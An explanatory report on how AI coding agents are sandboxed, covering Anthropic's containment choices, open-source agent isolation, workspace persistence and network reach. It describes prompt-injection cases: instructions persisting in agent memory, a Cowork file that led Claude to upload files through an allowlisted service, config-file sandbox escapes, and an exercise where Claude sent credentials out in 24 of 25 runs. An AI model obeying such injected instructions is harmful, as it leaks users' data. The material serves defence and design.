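Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is the most detailed public account of these choices. Anthropic runs Claude's code behind one of three boundaries, depending mainly on whose machine is at risk and what the user can be expected to notice.

In claude.ai, the chat product, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the user has little to supervise. The risk falls on Anthropic and its other customers, whose sessions run on the same infrastructure. A plain container shares the host's kernel, which would be a serious weakness here, so Anthropic chose stronger isolation.

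Claude Code, the coding agent, works on the developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. Anthropic at first relied on asking for permission, reasoning that developers can read and judge shell commands. Users soon became less attentive to the requests, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on the Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write to its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. Broad read access is risky because a developer's files often include passwords, and the network restriction may be the only thing preventing them from leaving the machine.

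Cowork is a desktop product for office work. Anthropic did not expect its users to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine, using the virtualisation software that comes with macOS or Windows. The virtual machine can access only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside it. A user can make a shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The virtual machine limits damage to what the user has shared, but Claude can still ruin files in a writable folder.

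At first the harness, which Anthropic calls the agent loop, ran inside Cowork's virtual machine too. This had a security advantage. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a clever injection or a careless click can cause it to exempt a command it shouldn't. Cowork had no such process, so nothing could exempt a command.

Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine anyway, for reliability. Whenever the machine failed to start, the product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. With the loop outside, Claude can still answer when that happens. Anthropic judges that the move reduced security only a little, because the code still runs inside the virtual machine. That seems reasonable as long as the outer loop can't run commands on the host, but Anthropic gives no test results to support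 it.

Anthropic also moved local connectors, the small programs through which Claude uses other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. Some of them, such as those for local databases, had to run directly on the computer anyway. Users and administrators now have to trust connectors like any other installed program. A company that approves Cowork because of its virtual machine should therefore review the connectors separately.

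### Standard parts, custom parts and blind spots

Across the three products, Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp were dependable, while parts it had built itself failed. In Cowork, a custom network traffic filter failed. In Claude Code, outsiders reported three flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026 that let it process material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. A stranger's project could therefore run code on a developer's machine before any protections applied. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings.

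Anthropic attributes this to attackers having tested the standard components for years. This is plausible, but it comes from one company, which can report only the failures that somebody found. Standard components also have flaws. The flaw that compromised the host in Red Hat's test was in the Linux kernel, which gets more scrutiny than almost any other program. A buyer can reasonably conclude that reviewers should start with whatever the vendor wrote itself, and that somebody has to keep the standard components up to date. Whether virtual machines will contain very capable agents is a separate question.

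Strong isolation also caused a problem for Anthropic's business customers. Many companies install endpoint detection software on their computers to spot attacks. When Cowork runs, this software shows one large virtual-machine process but nothing that happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these are no substitute for live monitoring. Before choosing a virtual machine, a firm that needs to stop an agent mid-run should therefore ask what its security staff will be able to see.

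### What open-source coding agents use

Rombaut examined how 13 open-source coding agents isolate the commands they run. He chose them from 22 candidates because they were built for software work, had readable code and differed enough from one another. He read one specific version of each agent's code, with help from language models, and recorded the file and line behind each claim. He later rechecked 296 claims, confirming 267, correcting 19 and accepting 10 as minor simplifications, but nobody else repeated the analysis.

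| Isolation | Agents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | 5 |
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI | 1 |
| None | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode | 3 |
| A new process for each command | mini-swe-agent | 1 |
| Saved copies of the files, for undoing changes | Cline | 1 |
| Edits held in memory until accepted | Moatless Tools | 1 |
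| Not applicable, since the model runs no commands | Agentless | 1 |

Only the six agents in the first two rows are listed with a boundary that limits what a command can reach. A new process for each command has the same permissions as the previous one. Saved copies help to repair a project, but they don't stop a command from reading a password. None of the 13 agents is listed as using gVisor or a virtual machine.

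The five agents that run in Docker containers were all built mainly to solve benchmark problems without supervision. Of the five meant for interactive use on a developer's machine, only OpenAI's Codex CLI has a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The other four rely mostly on the user's approval or supervision. They include OpenCode and Gemini CLI, the two most popular agents in the study by GitHub stars.

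The study left out agents whose code is not public, including Claude Code, and its results apply only to the versions it examined. Buyers of commercial products mostly have to rely on documentation. The 2025 AI Agent Index lists nine of 30 agents with documented isolation, a figure that isn't comparable with Rombaut's six of 13 because it depends on what was documented.

### A boundary for each delivery job

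For job (a), calculating the average delay, a gVisor container with no network access is a sensible choice. The calculation makes few system calls, so gVisor will barely slow it. The harness should run outside the container and supply a copy of the order file without addresses or customers' comments. If the machine held nothing else of value, a plain container would probably be enough.

Job (b) keeps the data and the script, and the agent may install packages to clean the data. Those packages contain code from people the shop doesn't know, and installing them would be slow under gVisor, so a small virtual machine is worth the extra memory. The shop should share only one host folder with the virtual machine, for the files it wants to keep.

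The choice of boundary makes much less difference to job (c), the one-off emails. A virtual machine would not stop a script from emailing the wrong 100 customers, because the job requires sending email. It is better to have the script produce a list of order numbers, which the small mail service described earlier then checks and uses. The script can run in the same gVisor container as job (a) and needs neither a network connection nor the mail password.

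Job (d), the nightly emails, runs with no model and no harness, so a person can read the finished script before approving it. The list of order numbers can go to the same mail service. If the script runs on the server that holds the shop's live order system, it should run in a small virtual machine, since a kernel flaw could otherwise expose every order. On a separate server, a container is enough, provided somebody installs kernel updates for as long as the job exists. Either way, the script's log should go outside the virtual machine or container, with an alert if no entry arrives, because a container that fails to start sends no emails and no error message.

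## Deciding whether the workspace is deleted or kept

Job (b) needs to keep only the cleaned data and the script, but a shop that keeps the whole workspace also keeps everything else the agent left there. That might include packages it tried and abandoned, a web server still running in the background and a password in a settings file. A stronger boundary doesn't help, because all of this is inside it.

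*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, includes credentials, permissions, records of unfinished tasks and triggers (conditions under which an agent acts unprompted), as well as memory, in the state that carries over between an agent's sessions. A saved credential, for example, can give access long after its owner meant it to expire. It is therefore better to decide whether to keep or delete each kind of state separately than to make one decision for the whole workspace.

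### What deletion removes and what a snapshot brings back

| What may remain | What deleting the machine does | What restoring a copy of the disk brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Erases those on the machine's own disk, but not those in a folder shared with the host | The files as they were at the time of the copy |
| Installed packages | Erases them | The same versions |
| Running processes | Stops them | Nothing, unless the copy includes memory |
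| Scheduled jobs | Stops those on the machine, but not those on other servers | The old schedule, including jobs somebody has since cancelled |
| The agent's memory files | Erases them, unless a cloud service holds them | Old entries, including ones somebody has since corrected |
| Credentials | Erases this copy, but leaves the credential valid | The copy, which works again unless the issuer has revoked it |

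Credentials need the most care because a password that the agent has copied elsewhere keeps working after the machine is gone, until the issuer revokes it. In Cowork, Anthropic therefore gives the virtual machine its own token for each session. The token has narrower rights than the user's login, and revoking it doesn't affect that login. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud, the hosted version of the company's coding agent, makes secrets available only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

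Memory can also be harder to delete than it looks. According to the documentation of the code editor VS Code, asking the agent to forget a memory held in the cloud only downvotes it. To remove it permanently, the user has to delete it in the settings on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The editor's commands for deleting local memory files don't affect memories in the cloud.

Vendors use "snapshot" and "checkpoint" almost interchangeably for a saved copy of an environment, so a buyer has to ask what the copy contains. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides a sandbox's state into the file system and the memory of its processes, and points out that restoring only one leaves the two inconsistent. Some coding agents go back to an earlier state by resetting the project's files with Git, which tracks changes to them. This undoes the edits, but a program that was already running keeps using what it read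 before the reset. *Planarian* (2026), another research system, saves the processes and the file system together to get a complete restore point.

Commercial services differ in the same way. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how the hosted service E2B pauses a sandbox and saves both its files and its memory, including running processes. By default, E2B keeps these snapshots until somebody deletes them. A customer who deletes the sandbox but forgets the snapshots has therefore kept all the saved files and memory, possibly including a password that a program had loaded. Restoring either kind of copy can't unsend an email, so checkpoints can undo only some actions.

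### Fly.io's case for keeping the machine

Kurt Mackey of the cloud hosting company Fly.io calls ephemeral sandboxes obsolete in *Code And Let Live* (January 2026). Fly.io sells an alternative called a Sprite, and Mackey admits that he is trying to sell something. A Sprite is a Linux virtual machine with a 100 GB disk. It starts in a second or two, sleeps when idle and keeps its files until its owner deletes it. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, repeats Fly.io's estimate that four hours of intensive coding on a Sprite cost about 46 cents. Fly.io sponsors some of Willison's work, which he discloses.

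A Sprite is a sandbox in the sense used here, because its owner can restrict which sites the code may contact. Mackey writes that the age of sandboxes is over, but he objects to deleting the workspace, not to isolating it. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want a virtual machine with no network access.

Much of the argument is about rebuilding the environment. An agent that starts on an empty machine has to reinstall the project's packages for every pull request, whereas on a Sprite it can go straight from one to the next. Restoring a snapshot with the packages already loaded can avoid much of this delay, as Sivaraman and colleagues' start-up times suggest, and the user can still delete the environment afterwards. Mackey considers snapshots of ephemeral sandboxes an expensive solution to an unnecessary problem. The expense matters to companies that develop them, but less to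 a customer who can rent a sandbox that already has them.

He also asks whether developers create a new environment every time they start a feature. They mostly don't on their own machines. But a program may work on its author's laptop only because of a package installed there months ago, so many teams automatically test each change on a clean machine. An agent's long-lived workspace can hide a missing dependency in the same way.

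Mackey also complains that ephemeral sandboxes have time limits. He guesses that 99% of agents' sandboxed runs need less than 15 minutes, but some jobs take much longer. For instance, he had an agent write the documentation for the Sprites interface by building and testing its examples one at a time. Such jobs are a good reason to want longer sessions, but not to keep the machine once the job is done, since a provider could let an environment run for two days and then delete it.

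His argument about storage is stronger. Because an agent can't rely on a file still being there tomorrow, developers set up databases and file stores outside the sandbox just to give it realistic data. This takes extra work and can also make the sandbox less safe. Each outside store needs a network connection and usually a credential, so a rule meant to limit what the code leaves behind also expands what the code can do. Outside stores do have advantages, such as their own access rules, backups and a clear list of what they hold. For the shop's two files, though, a database would be excessive, and a shared folder would be enough without requiring a network connection.

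A lasting machine can also run the finished application where the agent can watch it. Mackey cites Phoenix.new, a Fly.io service whose agent reads the logs of the application it wrote and investigates when users run into errors. He concedes that developers can also send logs to an agent elsewhere, but finds this more trouble. He doesn't mention that this arrangement is risky because logs often contain text typed by strangers. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log line crafted to include an instruction to delete a running program. An agent on the same machine as the live application can act on such an instruction immediately.

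The post describes software that never leaves the workspace. Mackey and Claude built a program to manage his children's devices, and when he wrote the post, he had been running it on a Sprite for a month. When he wants a change, he asks Claude to make it on the same machine. He writes that for this application "dev is prod, prod is dev", meaning that he develops it on the live system.

Deleting that workspace would delete the application, so he has to keep it. The arrangement is reasonable because the people affected are his family, who can quickly tell him if it breaks. The drawback is that every experiment happens on the live system. Restoring a checkpoint would also be harder than on a development machine, because the program stores its data on the Sprite. Going back to Monday's disk would lose any device he added on Tuesday.

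Mackey himself says he would not serve millions of people from a Sprite, and that most of his team at Fly.io, which sells Sprites, don't share his view of where software is going. One colleague who disagrees, and who wrote *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* (2026), would use a Sprite only to build and test an application, then package it as a container and run it on Fly.io's older service.

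The post doesn't measure how much better agents work on a machine that lasts. The best figures on the benefit of keeping something between sessions come from *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026). GitHub lets its Copilot agents save facts about a project for later sessions. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had these memories and 83% when it didn't. GitHub was testing its own product, but it properly compared two groups. The result supports keeping a few facts but doesn't show that keeping a whole machine helps, since several Copilot agents share the memories wherever they run.

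### One fresh environment per session

Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox that several users share over time can carry material from one user to the next. Mackey's Sprite avoids this problem because it has a single owner, but the risk is a strong objection to a company reusing one workspace for many customers, since a file left behind, such as a tax return, could be exposed to another customer.

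Even with a single user and no attacker, one task can contaminate another. For example, the shop's agent might save last month's cleaned orders as `orders_clean.csv`. If this month's cleaning step then fails, the script finds the old file and calculates last month's average again without reporting an error. On a fresh machine, the file would be missing and the script would stop.

A fresh environment also has a known starting state. Ding and colleagues note that if an agent resets after each task, a designer can mostly judge its safety from the current prompt and permissions. If an agent goes wrong in a workspace that has lasted 200 sessions, the cause may lie in any of them, and somebody has to search the disk for it.

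Runs are easier to reproduce for the same reason. Engineers who want to know why a calculation failed can rerun it with the same input on an identical new machine. This works only if the machine is identical, and a fresh environment that downloads the latest version of every package will differ from one built last week. The model may also write different code the second time, so the engineers need a copy of the code from the failed run.

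An attacker who gets into a fresh environment also finds less to steal or use. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists what piles up in long-running sandboxes: downloaded packages, generated scripts, saved credentials and confidential code from earlier projects. An intruder could even use tools the agent installed for a job it finished months ago.

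However, Anthropic acknowledges that deleting the files after each claude.ai session limits what Claude can do there. Deleting the machine also doesn't guarantee that runs are separate, because they may share a store that nobody thought of as part of the environment. This happened at OpenAI in 2026 with runs that were supposed to be separate.

### Instructions that return at every start

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the session in which the agent reads it, but if the agent saves it, the harness may load it again in the next session. Anthropic lists several places where this can happen, including the agent's memory, shared workspaces, the folders where scheduled agents keep notes, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. An instruction that arrived in a stranger's email then appears among the agent's own notes, where it looks like something the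 user asked for.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, while an agent that stores the preference might forward all of them.

They measured how often such instructions persist across sessions. Their agents worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task ran in a new session, and one of five memory systems carried information between sessions. The researchers added an attacker's instruction once, to something the agent read in the first session. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, four of the memory systems stored the instruction in some form in at least about 98% of runs, and the fifth did so in 61%. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in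 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system.

These results don't estimate everyday risk, because every agent in the experiment read an attack and every memory system automatically processed a record of each session. The attack was also less effective when the memory was full of harmless material. In a separate test, the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, and the attacker then succeeded in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the system. With the worst-affected system, though, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs, which were often longer than in the first test.

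Companies have already tried to exploit AI assistants' memory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported, in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, finding 50 different prompts written for this purpose in links sent by email over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 companies, which had hidden them behind buttons offering an AI summary of a web page. A typical prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

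Telling the model to be careful does not reliably stop it from storing false memories. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be made to store them, and that protective wording in the prompt worked inconsistently across models. Memory systems that save and retrieve a lot help agents most on long tasks, but they also give attackers more opportunities, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026).

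GitHub uses a more promising check. Each fact about a project is stored with references to the lines of code that support it, and the harness prompts the agent to look at those lines before relying on the fact. GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code or cited lines that didn't exist, and reports that the agents caught and corrected them in every test, though it doesn't say how many tests it ran. The check works because the agent can compare these memories with the code, but the code can't show whether a user really prefers invoices to go to a certain address. A cautious operator would therefore let the agent store only facts it can check, and have the user enter preferences by hand.

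The danger grows with the age of the workspace, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each session has a 0.1% chance of storing a bad instruction, independently of the others, and that nobody ever removes one. After 250 sessions, or about a year of working days, the workspace holds at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 0.22,$$

or 22%. A fresh environment inherits none. The agent can still read a bad instruction during a fresh session and act on it at once, so deletion prevents only the later harm.

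Nobody has measured the 0.1%. Anthropic reports that single injection attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a public benchmark, and that the success rate rose to between 5% and 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. But most ordinary sessions contain no attack, and a successful attack may not store anything. An agent that only reads the shop's own files will have a much lower rate than one that reads strangers' web pages all day.

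### Files that a trusted program runs later

A coding agent usually works in a project folder that the sandbox shares with the developer's computer. The sandbox limits what the agent's code can do, but not what happens when a program outside the sandbox opens the files. An editor may start a helper program named in the project's settings, and Git runs small programs called hooks at certain moments, such as before it records a change. If the agent has altered the settings or a hook, by mistake or because of an injected instruction, a trusted program then runs the result with the developer's full permissions.

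In July 2026 the firm Pillar Security reported weaknesses of this kind in four popular coding tools from three companies. The companies have since fixed most of them, but Google left two unpatched, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Deleting the sandbox after each session would not have helped, because the altered file is in the shared folder, which is kept when the sandbox is deleted.

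NVIDIA's security team says the sandbox must stop the agent from changing any configuration file for the agent or its tools, even inside the workspace. The user must not be able to approve an exception, since one careless approval could let code out of the sandbox. Anyone who wants to change such a file has to edit it by hand.

Some tools partly work this way. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the Codex documentation, lets the agent write to a project but not to the folder that defines the development container, and blocks access to files that contain secrets. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, writes that Codex also keeps the Git folder and the Codex settings folder read-only inside a writable project, regardless of the user's policy. His post is a third-party account, so a firm that relies on this protection should test it.

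The rule conflicts with a common way of giving agents a memory. NVIDIA names CLAUDE.md among the files that can give an attacker lasting influence over an agent, but many teams want the agent to use that file to record what it has learned. These teams can have the agent propose new lines for a person to add. This is slower, but somebody then reads every instruction before it becomes permanent.

Not every risky file can be protected. *Workspace trust*, a page in Docker's sandbox documentation, lists the kinds of files an agent can change in a shared workspace, including those that specify how to build a project and which packages it needs. An agent often has to edit these files to do its work, and a developer who then builds the project on the host runs whatever they contain.

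Docker advises treating the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before trusting them on the host. With Docker's default settings, the changes appear on the host immediately, so reviewing them after opening the project in an editor may be too late. It is safer to compare the files in a program that only displays text, and to build and test the project inside the sandbox.

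The script from job (b) is one such file. If an employee finds it in the shared folder and runs it on the office computer, it gets the employee's permissions and none of the container's limits. The shop should run it only in the container, even after someone has read it.

### Keeping some things and deleting the rest

Most jobs need something between a permanent machine and a completely empty one, and the simplest option is to keep the files and delete the machine. For job (b), the shop can keep a folder with the script, the cleaned data and a list of packages with their exact versions. Each day the harness starts a new virtual machine, installs the listed packages, attaches the folder and runs the script. It then deletes the machine, along with any background processes, schedules and files left outside the folder.

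The harness should attach the script and the package list as read-only and allow writing only where the data goes. An injected instruction could then corrupt that day's data but couldn't change the script that runs the next day. When the script needs changing, the agent can write a new version to a separate folder, and an employee can compare the two before replacing the old one. Customers' comments should stay out of the kept data, since an instruction hidden in one would still be there the next day.

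Some projects take too long to set up every day. For these, Willison suggests preparing a Sprite, saving a checkpoint, running the untrusted code and then restoring the clean checkpoint. A Sprite's disk consists of unchanging blocks of data in a remote store and a map of where each block belongs. Saving a checkpoint takes about 0.3 seconds because it saves only the map, and restoring is also quick because it puts the old map back without copying the blocks.

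Restoring a checkpoint works only if the checkpoint is clean. If somebody saves a new one every evening, a bad instruction that arrives on Tuesday will be in every checkpoint from then on. It is safer to save checkpoints only after setting up the machine, before the agent has read anything from outside. Restoring may not remove secrets either. According to the documentation Willison found on the machine, a Sprite makes its last five checkpoints available as ordinary files, so a password deleted from the disk may still be readable in one of them.

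Where the workspace has to last for a while, somebody can rebuild it on a schedule. NVIDIA suggests weekly for virtual machines. With the illustrative 0.1% rate and five sessions a week, rebuilding doesn't change the chance that an instruction gets in at some point during the year, which is still 22%. It changes how long the instruction stays. In a workspace that lasts all 250 sessions, the expected number of sessions that start with a bad instruction already present is

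$$\sum_{k=0}^{249} \left(1 - 0.999^{k}\right) \approx 29,$$

where $k$ is the number of sessions before the current one. With weekly rebuilding, $k$ never exceeds 4, and the total for the year falls to about 0.5. Most of the benefit of a fresh environment is therefore available at a fifth of the rebuilding. But it disappears if whoever rebuilds the workspace copies the old folder into it unread, because the instruction comes along with everything else.

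Expiry dates can also remove things nobody remembers to delete. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot Memory deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. The 28 days may start again whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses an entry, so a false entry that keeps passing the check and being used could stay indefinitely. A fixed maximum age would remove it, but the agent would also have to relearn some things that were true.

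Credentials and snapshots should also have a fixed end date, since neither becomes safer with age. Job (d) needs a lasting schedule and access to the mail service, but neither has to be permanent. If both expire after three months, the nightly emails stop unless someone at the shop decides to continue them. The shop should also set a reminder for a week before the expiry date, so that the emails don't stop by oversight.

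## Limiting what the code can reach

Even if a shop deletes its agent's workspace every evening, code running there during the day can still leak the customer list if it has somewhere to send it. Blocking unknown websites may not prevent this, because data can also leave through connections the shop has allowed.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs a stranger's program on confidential data. The system already stops the program from opening files it has no right to, but the customer also wants to be sure that it passes nothing on to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

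- The program can store data where its owner can read it, for instance in a temporary file that exists only while the program runs.
- It can hide data in output it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, since the owner gets a copy.
- It can use something nobody intended for communication, which Lampson called a covert channel. By alternating between heavy and light work, for instance, it can slow the computer in a pattern that another program observes.

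The average delay from job (a) can carry hidden data, as the bill can, which matters if the shop's website displays that average. If the harness accepts only a number from 0.0 to 99.9 with one decimal place, there are 1,000 possible values, so one run can leak at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. If the harness instead accepts a 2,000-character report, the script can include the email addresses of all 100 waiting customers, at 20 characters each.

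Covert channels are harder to close. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that closing them would slow a system down unreasonably, while closing the other channels would add little overhead. Lampson suggested a less demanding measure, limiting how much data they can carry. At one bit per second, for example, an order file of 100,000 bytes would take about nine days to leak, but a 40-character password would take just over five minutes. A firm therefore has little to fear from such a slow channel if it keeps passwords out of the sandbox and ends each run within minutes.

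Lampson also pointed out that a customer has evidence of a wrong answer but usually has none of a leak. Anthropic describes the same problem with agents. After an injected instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

### Working out the full reach

Lampson's strictest rule barred a confined program from calling any other program, but he thought this impractical. His alternative allows a call if the customer trusts the other program not to leak data or confines it too. An allowlist alone doesn't meet this condition, because a permitted service may contact other systems at the code's request.

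The full reach takes a few steps to work out:

1. List the destinations the sandbox may contact.
2. For each one, add every system that a request can make it contact.
3. Repeat step 2 for the systems just added, until nothing new appears.

If $D_0$ is the allowlist and $D_k$ is the list after $k$ rounds, then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,y : \text{a request can make some } x \in D_k \text{ contact } y\,\}.$$

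The list is complete when a round adds nothing new to it. The complete list is the code's transitive reach, and it determines the set $R$ in the earlier formula for the action space.

Suppose the shop wants the average delay as a PDF, so it lets the sandbox contact only a report service in the office. After making a PDF, the service notifies an automation server and forwards any follow-up steps in the request. The automation server can send email and update orders, because employees use it for both.

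| Round | Newly reachable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Report service | It is on the allowlist |
| 1 | Automation server | The report service forwards follow-up steps to it |
| 2 | Mail server and order database | The automation server has credentials for both |
| 3 | Nothing | |

The allowlist has one entry, but the code can reach four systems. It could email customers or alter orders, even though it only needs to calculate an average.

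The shop should cut the connection from the report service to the automation server. Blocking the report service would leave the shop without its PDF, and removing the automation server's mail credential would disrupt other work and leave the order database exposed. If managers want the PDF by email, the automation server can check a folder every hour and send any new report to one fixed address. The email would still contain the script's output, but the script couldn't choose the recipient or trigger anything else.

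The example is dangerous partly because the automation server acts with its own permissions, whoever sent the request. Podala Narasimha recommends that requests carry the identity of both the user and the agent, and that each service allow only what both may do. Under this rule, the server would refuse to send email for job (a), because the agent isn't allowed to send any.

The list also needs updating. Anthropic warns that a remote tool's behaviour can change after a firm approves it, whereas a firm can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version. Even a routine service can matter, as the one that supplied software packages did in the 2026 incident at OpenAI.

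### Allowlists and the functions behind them

The simplest control is to give the code no network connection. Podala Narasimha's design blocks all traffic by default, then opens the few connections an agent needs. Sandboxes for generated code usually get no outside connection. Apart from covert channels, the code can then leak data only through its output, shared folders and any tools the harness offers it.

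Code that needs a network connection gets an allowlist of permitted destinations. Podala Narasimha's lists use host names because the IP addresses of outside services change. But a host name rule controls where a request goes, not what the service does with it.

An outside report about Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine, showed Anthropic that data can leave a sandbox through an approved service. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and sent other files from the folder to the attacker's account on that service, and the sandbox allowed the transfer, as designed.

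Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the allowlist as permission to use every function that the domain offers. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but approving the domain that Cowork needed to reach the model also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix was a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, inside the virtual machine. It forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's credentials no longer work there. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which removes a connection that would otherwise appear in round 1 of the reach calculation. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. However, the proxy shares a kernel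 with the code it restricts, so code that took over the kernel might be able to interfere with the proxy.

Anyone reviewing an allowlist can note next to each domain what account holders can do there. For instance, a site that hosts software usually lets people publish projects and post comments as well as download packages.

A proxy can also check the details of each request. In OpenShell, the operating-system sandbox that Red Hat tested, the proxy checks the destination, the port and the program making the request. It can optionally check the type of request and the path on the server. Red Hat's engineers themselves ran the command that sends out secrets instead of trying to trick the model into running it, so the proxy's success in blocking it didn't depend on the model being cautious.

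With such rules, the shop could allow downloads from one part of a site and refuse uploads. This would leave a smaller gap, since the code could still send data out by putting it in the addresses it requests.

Varda, Pai and Gupta write in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that filtering requests is hard because the proxy has to understand the full meaning of each one, which can depend on many parts of the request. They recommend writing a small interface that offers only the permitted functions. They are promoting a Cloudflare product built for this, but the argument is sound. The shop's mail service, which accepts an order number and sends a fixed message, is one such interface. Somebody has to write and maintain each interface, so filtering is still useful when the code has to work with an existing service.

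### Credentials the code can use but not read

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a task. One step in the prompt was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

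Anthropic's safeguards in the model rely on what the user wants, and here the user had asked for the task. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Either of two limits on the environment would have stopped the task: a network rule that blocked the outside address, or a file rule that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox relies on the network rule, so a developer who opens the network for one task may remove the only protection. Having both rules is safer because one still applies when somebody relaxes the other.

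After the exercise, employees discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, until somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. A list of what code can reach should include places like this, where another agent with different permissions may read what the code writes.

The most reliable way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the sandbox. Cloudflare describes a proxy that does this for a company's private code store. Code in the sandbox sends its request without a password, and the proxy adds the password after the request leaves the sandbox. Because the code never has the password, it can't leak it, whether the cause is an injected instruction, a deceived user or a mistake by the model.

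The code can still use the credential. If a proxy attaches the shop's mail password to every request for the mail server, a script can email anyone in the shop's name without knowing the password. But this access ends when the sandbox does, unlike access through a stolen password.

Short-lived, narrow tokens limit the damage if a credential leaks. Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that expire quickly and work with only one service, so a thief has little time and only one place to use them. A token's permissions can also be restricted. In *Code Mode*, Carey describes a Cloudflare service that reduces the agent's token to the permissions the user approves when connecting. This works only if users choose carefully, and some will presumably approve everything so that nothing fails later. A short expiry time also doesn't stop a harmful script that finishes before the token expires.

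Read-only access prevents an agent from making direct changes. Anthropic writes that a firm can deploy an agent far more broadly if it only reads a database than if it writes to a live system. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, and some of what it reads may give it more power, so Podala Narasimha's read-only roles exclude stored secrets.

These controls matter most in combination. Podala Narasimha cites an observation, popularised by Willison and turned by Meta into its "Agents Rule of Two", that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The one-off emails in job (c) have to go out, but the shop can keep customers' comments out of the order file and leave the addresses with the mail service. The rule helps little with ordinary mistakes, since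 a script can pick the wrong 100 customers without reading any untrusted text.

### Code that calls tools from inside a sandbox

Many agents use other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic launched in 2024 for describing tools to a model and calling them. Usually the harness gives the model a description of every tool, and each result passes through the model on its way to the next tool. This uses many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers usually charge for.

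Cloudflare's *Code Mode* proposes that the model write a program that calls the tools, so the model needs to read only the final result. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a similar method and gives the example of copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. A program can pass the transcript directly from one tool to the other.

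The largest reductions in token use come from extreme comparisons. Anthropic's example goes from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, a reduction of 98.7%. Carey reports a reduction of 99.9%, because two general tools that take up about 1,000 tokens give access to everything in Cloudflare's programming interface. Describing its more than 2,500 operations separately would take 1.17 million tokens, more than leading models could take in, so nobody would use that approach in practice. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) tested Red Hat's own version on identical tasks and found a smaller reduction of 53% in token overhead.

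*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) reports a more careful test. Rai, an independent researcher, set the analysis plan before the main experiment and gave three models 119 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as billing and customer support. In the main comparison, the models that wrote code also had descriptions of what each tool returns. Rai then repeated the code runs without those descriptions.

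| Model | Solved with ordinary tool calls | Solved with code | Solved with code, no return descriptions | Tokens saved by code with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

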